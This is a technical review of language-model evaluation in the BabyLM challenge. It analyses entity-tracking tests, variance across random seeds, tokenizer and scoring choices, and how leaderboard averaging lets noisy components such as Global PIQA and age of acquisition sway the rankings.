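The table compares the stories with BabyLM's boxes task, using the causal models of Haller and colleagues and *Different Corpora, Different Skills*.

| | BabyLM's boxes task | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Question | what a box contains | where an object is |
| Endings | five, of varying length | two, with equal numbers of words |
| Chance level | 20 | 50 |
| Parameters | 58 to 705 million | 70 million to 12 billion (Pythia) |
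| Training text | 10 to 100 million words | about 300 billion tokens (Pythia) |
| Scores | about 13 to 43 | 53.5 to 89.6 |

The number of parameters can't explain the difference on its own. Models with 360 and 705 million parameters, on either side of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, scored between 17 and 37 on the boxes after learning from 10 million words. The amount of text is a better candidate, because Pythia learned from thousands of times as much. But it isn't sufficient either, since the 70-million-parameter Pythia model learned from the same collection as the larger ones and still scored at about chance. Success on the stories probably requires both enough parameters and much more text than BabyLM allows, though only the need for enough parameters has been tested.

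The format must also matter, since GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed the original boxes task. In the stories, the model only has to locate one object, which takes a single lookup. To list what a box contains, it has to find every object that was put there and hasn't since been removed. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that earlier estimates of the size needed for entity tracking reflect the demands of the boxes task, which people would also find hard without pen and paper. Their results support this for locating an object, but don't show that a 410-million-parameter model could list the contents of a box. The results also don't cover models trained on 10 million words.

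Drożdż and Heilbron also caution that Pythia and OLMo 2 were trained partly on computer code. Their results therefore can't show whether models can learn entity tracking from ordinary prose alone, which is the question that matters for BabyLM.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The studies changed the format, model size and training text together. An experiment could change them one at a time with little or no new training, because Pythia's developers released versions saved at many stages of training and several BabyLM teams have published their models. The table lists four changes and what each explanation predicts.

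| Possible explanation | Change | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Length and frequency of the endings | Score the same ending after two different sets of operations | Untrained models fall to chance, and identical runs agree more closely |
| Type of question | Ask where an object is in the boxes texts, and what a container holds in the stories | Models do better when the question names the object, in both kinds of text |
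| Amount of training text | Test one size of Pythia at successive stages of training | Scores on both tests start near chance and rise with the amount of text |
| Reliance on the last mention | Add sentences that move "everything in the bag" without naming the objects | Accuracy drops sharply on these items |

The first change matters most for BabyLM. A model that tracks entities should assign a higher probability to "Box 1 contains the cup and the drum" after a text in which the drum moves to Box 1 than after one in which it moves to Box 4. As in EWoK, using the same ending in both cases would remove the effects of length and word frequency. Chance accuracy would be 50 per cent, as in the stories.

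The most informative test would be to run a 360-million-parameter BabyLM model on the stories. A score near 80 would mean that the model can track entities but the boxes format had hidden this. A score near 50 would point to a lack of training text, because the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is almost the same size and passes the test.

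## Comparing models by their scores

Most teams run these tests to find out which of two models is better. A test used this way has to be reliable, meaning that its score stays about the same when a team retrains the same type of model and changes only incidental details. Agreement between tests also matters. If two tests measure the same ability, models that score higher on one should score higher on the other, but this need not hold for tests of different abilities. Two unreliable tests will seem to disagree even if they measure the same ability.

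### Training the same model twice

The random seed determines a model's starting parameters and usually the order of its training text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* shows that the seed matters much more for some tests than for others. The study trained ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on the 1911 encyclopaedia and the other on BabyLM text, and then trained all 20 again with a second seed. The table shows the average difference within a pair, in percentage points, and how much that difference typically changed with the new seed.

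| Test | Average difference between the corpora | Typical change with a new seed |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 8.4, in favour of BabyLM text | 0.7 |
| BLiMP Supplement | 8.2, in favour of BabyLM text | 2.7 |
| Entity tracking | 8.0, in favour of the encyclopaedia | 7.7 |

One run per model would have been enough to find the difference on BLiMP, but on entity tracking the seed matters almost as much as the corpus. In one pair of 705-million-parameter models, the model trained on the encyclopaedia scored 13.7 points higher than the other with the first seed and 7.4 points lower with the second. If all designs vary this much, a team would need about a dozen pairs of runs to measure the difference between corpora to within four points.

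The usual margins of error don't account for how much scores change when a model is trained again. The same study resampled its test items 10,000 times to see how much its results depended on which items the test contained. For one design trained on 10 million words, the model trained on the encyclopaedia led on entity tracking by 22.3 points with the first seed (95 per cent interval 19.2 to 25.0) and by 17.0 with the second (14.0 to 19.8). Each result lies outside the other's interval, because each interval describes only one trained model.

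A small effect in a consistent direction is better evidence than a large one whose direction varies. Bylinina found that starting from image-based embeddings raised COMPS scores by only about one point, but this was the only zero-shot result in the BabyLM suite that had the same sign with all three seeds. In her experiments, scores on EWoK items about number rose by an average of 6.5 points across nine configurations, but they rose in only six of them.

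Few teams can do many reruns, and some reruns test less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues trained their leading model twice from the same parent model, with different seeds for the last stage, and the two average scores differed by only 0.015 points. This is weak evidence of how much the result would vary if they trained the model from scratch each time. They also repeated the fine-tuning of three finished models with a second seed, which raised the GLUE scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

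### Tokenizers, sequence length and scoring mode

Choices that teams often treat as technical details can affect scores as much as the ideas being tested. Charpentier and colleagues concluded from the 2025 BabyLM entries that tokenization, sequence length and the timing of parameter updates often brought gains at least as large as those from new architectures. A study in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* re-examined ELC-BERT, the best entry of 2023, and found that most of its architecture's advantage disappeared when it no longer had an advantage in training time.

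The effect of a tokenizer depends on the model and the test. In Păpușoi and Nisioi's comparison, changing the tokenizer hardly affected GPT-BERT's BLiMP score but moved its Supplement score by several points, so model rankings on the Supplement may partly reflect differences between tokenizers.

One trained model can also get two scores on the same test, depending on whether it is scored as a causal or a masked model. The organisers scored their 2025 GPT-BERT baselines both ways. One 100-million-word version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks as a masked model, which sees the words on both sides, and 57.8 as a causal model, which reads from left to right. Its human-likeness score was higher as a causal model, at 23.8 against 18.5, and the organisers' combined average was 40.8 both ways. Either way of scoring is valid, but a team that reports the higher score for each test gains an advantage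 over models scored only one way.

Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Best Sequence Length for BabyLM?*, varied how many tokens a model reads at once in training, from 64 to 8,192. They trained OPT, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text in order and keeps a running memory, on the 100-million-word corpus. Both had about 125 million parameters. The best length depended on the test and the model. For OPT, short sequences gave the best scores on the two BLiMP tests, and the longest gave the best score on entity tracking. For Mamba, 128 tokens gave the best score on entity tracking.

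Long training sequences probably don't help OPT follow the boxes. The longest items in BabyLM's version run to about 250 tokens, so being able to read 8,192 makes no difference during the test. Sequence length also changed how often the models were updated. Every update used 64 sequences, so the model with the longest sequences updated its parameters about 128 times less often than the one with the shortest. Salhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of sequence length from that of update frequency. Their text and summary table also give different best lengths for BLiMP and EWoK, which suggests that scores on those tests differ little between lengths.

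Long sequences helped most on the made-up adjectives, where OPT scored about 90. If that is a correlation of 0.9, as the test's scoring implies, a rule that uses only the adjective's ending could do about as well.

### One change, opposite results

If two tests measured the same ability, a change in training should move both scores in the same direction. The clearest case where this didn't happen is the encyclopaedia study. Training on the encyclopaedia nearly always gave the higher score on entity tracking, but training on BabyLM text gave the higher score on both BLiMP tests in all 20 comparisons.

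The BabyLM models' larger number of training tokens might have produced this pattern. They had 1.37 times as many tokens for the same number of words, because of differences in tokenization and the markers between BabyLM's mostly very short passages. The researchers therefore retrained four BabyLM models with the same number of updates as their counterparts. All four still led on the two grammar tests, by 5.5 to 7.5 points on BLiMP. The models trained on the encyclopaedia still led on entity tracking in three of the four comparisons and trailed by 1.3 points in the fourth.

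The other possible cause was the text that the 128-token limit cut off from longer entity-tracking items. With a limit of 256, the encyclopaedia still led in all ten pairs, though in one by only 0.3 points. The missing text therefore did not cause the pattern, but the check covered only the first seed, where the encyclopaedia had also led in every pair at the 128-token limit.

The study shows that the grammar tests and the entity-tracking test don't simply measure one general quality of a model. It can't show that the entity-tracking test measures entity tracking, because a preference for endings of a certain length would also make scores on that test differ from scores on BLiMP.

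### Simpler and harder text

Velasco and Roque tried to isolate the effect of how hard the training text is to read. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite two billion tokens of educational web pages in simpler words and shorter sentences. They then trained models of six sizes, from 28 to 500 million parameters, on either the original or the simplified version. They concluded that simpler text can help with linguistic knowledge, while harder text tends to help with world knowledge and entity tracking. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, when models were trained on the simplified text instead of the original.

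| Test | Average change with simpler text | Model sizes that improved |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.0 | 3 of 6 |
| BLiMP Supplement | +1.6 | 6 of 6 |
| EWoK | −0.5 | 1 of 6 |
| Entity tracking | −3.8 | 2 of 6 |
| ARC-Easy | −2.9 | 1 of 6 |
| PIQA | +0.6 | 4 of 6 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | 3 of 6 |

Grammar scores improved on the BLiMP Supplement but not on BLiMP itself. Every difference on the Supplement was a gain, the smallest at 124 million parameters. None of the six EWoK differences is large enough to rule out chance. The entity-tracking differences are larger, up to 8.2 points, but Haller and colleagues found a 19-point gap between identical runs, and Velasco and Roque pretrained each model with only one seed.

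Harder text may not explain the better results on knowledge either. Simplifying the corpus shortened it by about 15 per cent, and about a fifth of the paragraphs fell below the researchers' 80 per cent threshold for similarity in meaning to the originals. Models trained on the simplified version may have scored lower on science questions because the rewriting removed some of the science.

The experiment at best suggests that the tests measure different things. Its result is consistent with the encyclopaedia study on entity tracking. Scores on the Supplement rose steadily while BLiMP scores stayed flat, a useful warning that the same text can have different effects on two tests with nearly the same name. Bylinina found that images raised COMPS scores and left BLiMP scores unchanged, which is better evidence of separate abilities because she had a reason to expect this result.

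### Fine-tuned tasks and human data

Models' scores on some tests do correlate closely. When the BabyLM organisers shortened their set of fine-tuned tasks in 2025, they kept only one task from each pair on which models' results were consistently and highly correlated, such as the inference tasks MNLI and QNLI.

Zero-shot and fine-tuned results agree less well. The 2025 entries that matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP still fell short of it on GLUE. In Velasco and Roque's experiment, the simplified text changed the average of the seven fine-tuned tasks by less than a point at every model size. Models in the same experiment that were fine-tuned from random parameters averaged 61 to 62.5, which is a better baseline for these tasks than the average of about 57 from always choosing the more common label. Pretraining added six to nine points. On the pronoun task, WSC, the models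 without pretraining did better than the pretrained ones in all 12 comparisons, so the WSC score doesn't reflect what a model learned in pretraining.

Among the ten leading Strict-Small entries that Yang and colleagues compared, GLUE scores had almost no correlation with BLiMP scores (0.12) but a strong one with entity tracking scores (0.76). The stronger correlation does not establish that entity tracking and GLUE draw on the same understanding of a passage. Three of the ten entries come from one account, and another two share a parent model. The correlation could also arise if some type of model both fine-tunes well and happens to prefer the right endings in the boxes task. Choosing entries for their high totals distorts the correlations further, since a model that is weak on one component must be strong on another to make the list.

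BabyLM's two comparisons with people each have their own scale. The reading score starts from measurements of how long people look at each word. Word length, word frequency and similar factors explain part of the variation in these times, and the score is the share of the remainder that the model's probabilities explain:

$$q=\frac{R_1^2-R_0^2}{1-R_0^2}$$

$R_0^2$ is the proportion of variance explained without the model, and $R_1^2$ is the proportion explained with it. If the model raises the proportion from 20 to 24 per cent, $q$ is 0.04/0.80 = 0.05, or 5 on a percentage scale. The age-of-acquisition score correlates the age at which children learn each word with an estimate of when the model learned it, based on the word's probability in successive saved versions of the model.

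In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found that entries with higher language scores also tended to have higher human-likeness scores, except in the Strict-Small track. The scores they print for the best models and the baselines fit this, with a correlation of about 0.5 for Strict and −0.4 for Strict-Small. But each correlation uses only 11 rows, some of them the same model scored in two ways, and neither is clearly different from zero. In Strict-Small, MoEP won on human likeness with 31.5 and scored 53.2 on language, while Edman and Fraser's winning masked model scored 8.4 on human likeness and 58.3 on language.

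Another model by Edman and Fraser, trained with a variant of the same method, had nearly the same language score, 58.0, but scored 26.7 on human likeness. An 18-point difference in human likeness between such similar models makes it hard to attribute the Strict-Small exception to learning from little text. Unreliable human-likeness scores would be enough to hide a correlation. The language average also seems to mix zero-shot and fine-tuned tasks, so it's unclear from this finding how either kind relates to reading times.

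### The BabyLM average

Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable. Wasserman and Beauchemin point out that their model's 85.97 per cent on French minimal pairs beat the best scores then posted in the multilingual track for English (80.75), Dutch (81.70) and Chinese (78.60). Each language has its own benchmark, and the French one may be easier.

The leaderboard nevertheless needs one number per model. In 2026 it is the plain average of nine component scores:

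$$O=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9}m_j=\frac{7N+2H}{9}$$

$N$ is the average of the seven language components (the six zero-shot tests and GLUE), and $H$ is the average of the reading and age-of-acquisition scores. The 2025 average gave the two groups equal weight, so a point of human likeness counted for more than twice as much as it does now, and averages from the two years are not comparable.

A model would average 35.0 if it guessed on every zero-shot test, always gave the more common label on the fine-tuned tasks and had no relation to human data. The highest entry in the September snapshot averaged 42.25. Of the 7.2 points between them, 3.5 come from the two BLiMP tests, 1.3 from GLUE, 1.0 from entity tracking, 0.9 from reading times, and 0.5 from EWoK, COMPS and Global PIQA together. The point from entity tracking is doubtful, because the entry scored 29.4 on that test, well below the 42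 that Bylinina's untrained masked models reached.

### Entries tenths of a point apart

Yang and colleagues recorded the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September 2026, before the workshop, which is listed in ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* as taking place on 28 October. The organisers decide the workshop's awards separately. The table shows four of the ten entries compared, starting with the best of the AI system's own models. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest scores among all ten.

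| Component | Principle-guided | RecGPT-10M | Wordpiece-24-4 | BabySteps | Spread among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 68.27 | 73.11 | 70.20 | 71.60 | 5.98 |
| BLiMP Supplement | 63.28 | 61.73 | 66.52 | 63.93 | 10.51 |
| EWoK | 49.82 | 52.62 | 52.10 | 51.94 | 6.25 |
| COMPS | 52.16 | 55.43 | 54.04 | 53.13 | 3.38 |
| Entity tracking | 29.40 | 16.59 | 21.82 | 27.95 | 12.81 |
| Global PIQA | 40.05 | 40.68 | 36.08 | 36.15 | 4.60 |
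| GLUE | 69.05 | 66.64 | 69.18 | 70.44 | 5.15 |
| Reading times | 8.20 | 6.92 | 1.84 | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Age of acquisition | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −15.10 | 15.10 |
| **Average** | 42.25 | 41.53 | 41.31 | 40.86 | 1.58 |

RecGPT-10M and Wordpiece-24-4 are 0.22 points apart. RecGPT-10M is three points ahead on BLiMP and five ahead on reading times, but behind on the Supplement, entity tracking and GLUE. A researcher who wants a model with good grammar would probably choose RecGPT-10M over the leader, because the leader scores nearly five points lower on BLiMP.

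All nine components have equal weight, but those on which the models' scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. Scores vary most on age of acquisition and entity tracking, and entity tracking is the least reliable of the zero-shot tests. The next table gives each entry's rank among the ten under different ways of averaging.

| Average | Principle-guided | RecGPT-10M | Wordpiece-24-4 | BabySteps |
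|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 2026 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Both groups weighted equally, as in 2025 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Language components only | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Without age of acquisition | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Without entity tracking | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

BabySteps ranks first or near the bottom depending on one component, the age-of-acquisition score. This score is zero unless the correlation with children's data passes a statistical threshold (p ≤ 0.1), and nine of the ten entries got zero. A correlation of −0.151 passes only if it covers at least about 120 words. With that many words, a model with a correlation of 0.14 would get zero, while one with 0.16 would get 16 and gain 1.8 points on the overall average, more than the gap between the first and tenth entries. About one in ten models with no relation to children's learning would pass the threshold by chance, half of them with a negative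 score.

Bylinina's submissions also benefited from the human-likeness component. On 19 July 2026 her text-only model averaged 37.91, the version that started from images 39.63, and the version with extra generated pictures 40.62, which put it fifth in the track. Their human-likeness averages were 0.61, 7.74 and 12.19. Under the nine-part formula, human likeness accounts for about 2.6 of the 2.7 points gained, and Bylinina cautions that age of acquisition largely drives the human-likeness averages. The generated pictures did not improve results on her tests of object knowledge.

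### Averaging guesses with knowledge

A component on which every model guesses adds the same expected amount to every model's average, plus a random amount that differs between models. Global PIQA has so few items that a guesser's score typically varies by about 3.3 points around 37.5. After division by nine, two independent guessers typically differ by about half a point in the overall average, and the difference can easily reach a full point. The overall averages of the eight external entries in the snapshot span only 1.13 points.

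If one model is truly four points better on BLiMP and the two are otherwise equal, it leads the overall average by only 0.44 points. If both models guess on Global PIQA, noise from that component alone will put the weaker model ahead overall about one time in five, before counting any noise from the other eight.

The AI system's second model scored 0.23 points higher than its first, and Yang and colleagues present this gain as a test of a principle for training on little text. About three quarters of the gain comes from Global PIQA, where the second model got a net three more answers right out of 203. Most of the rest comes from entity tracking. On BLiMP, the Supplement and EWoK, the second model was slightly worse. Its training method may still be an improvement, since two runs with different seeds beat ordinary continued training, though only by 0.12 and 0.15 points. But a net three answers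 on a test where both models score within the range of guessing are poor evidence for a principle.

A parallel competition for Chinese has the opposite problem, because one component is too easy to separate the models. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 teams that trained models on at most 102 million words. The overall score is the average of three groups of tests: language understanding, the prediction of brain activity, and knowledge of the structure and pronunciation of Chinese characters. The organisers averaged by group so that a group with many tests would not dominate.

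The character tests still had the most influence on the overall ranking, because their scores had by far the widest spread. Among the top six teams, scores ranged from 56 to 92 on characters, from 56 to 61 on language understanding and from 33 to 34 on brain activity. The five best teams overall were also the five best on characters, in the same order, and the team with the best language understanding came sixth. The winning team had added 6.8 million words of facts about characters and grammar to its training text. According to Song and colleagues, its model could judge pairs of same-sounding characters that were not in the added text, but its knowledge of how characters are built depended much more on which facts the team had supplied.
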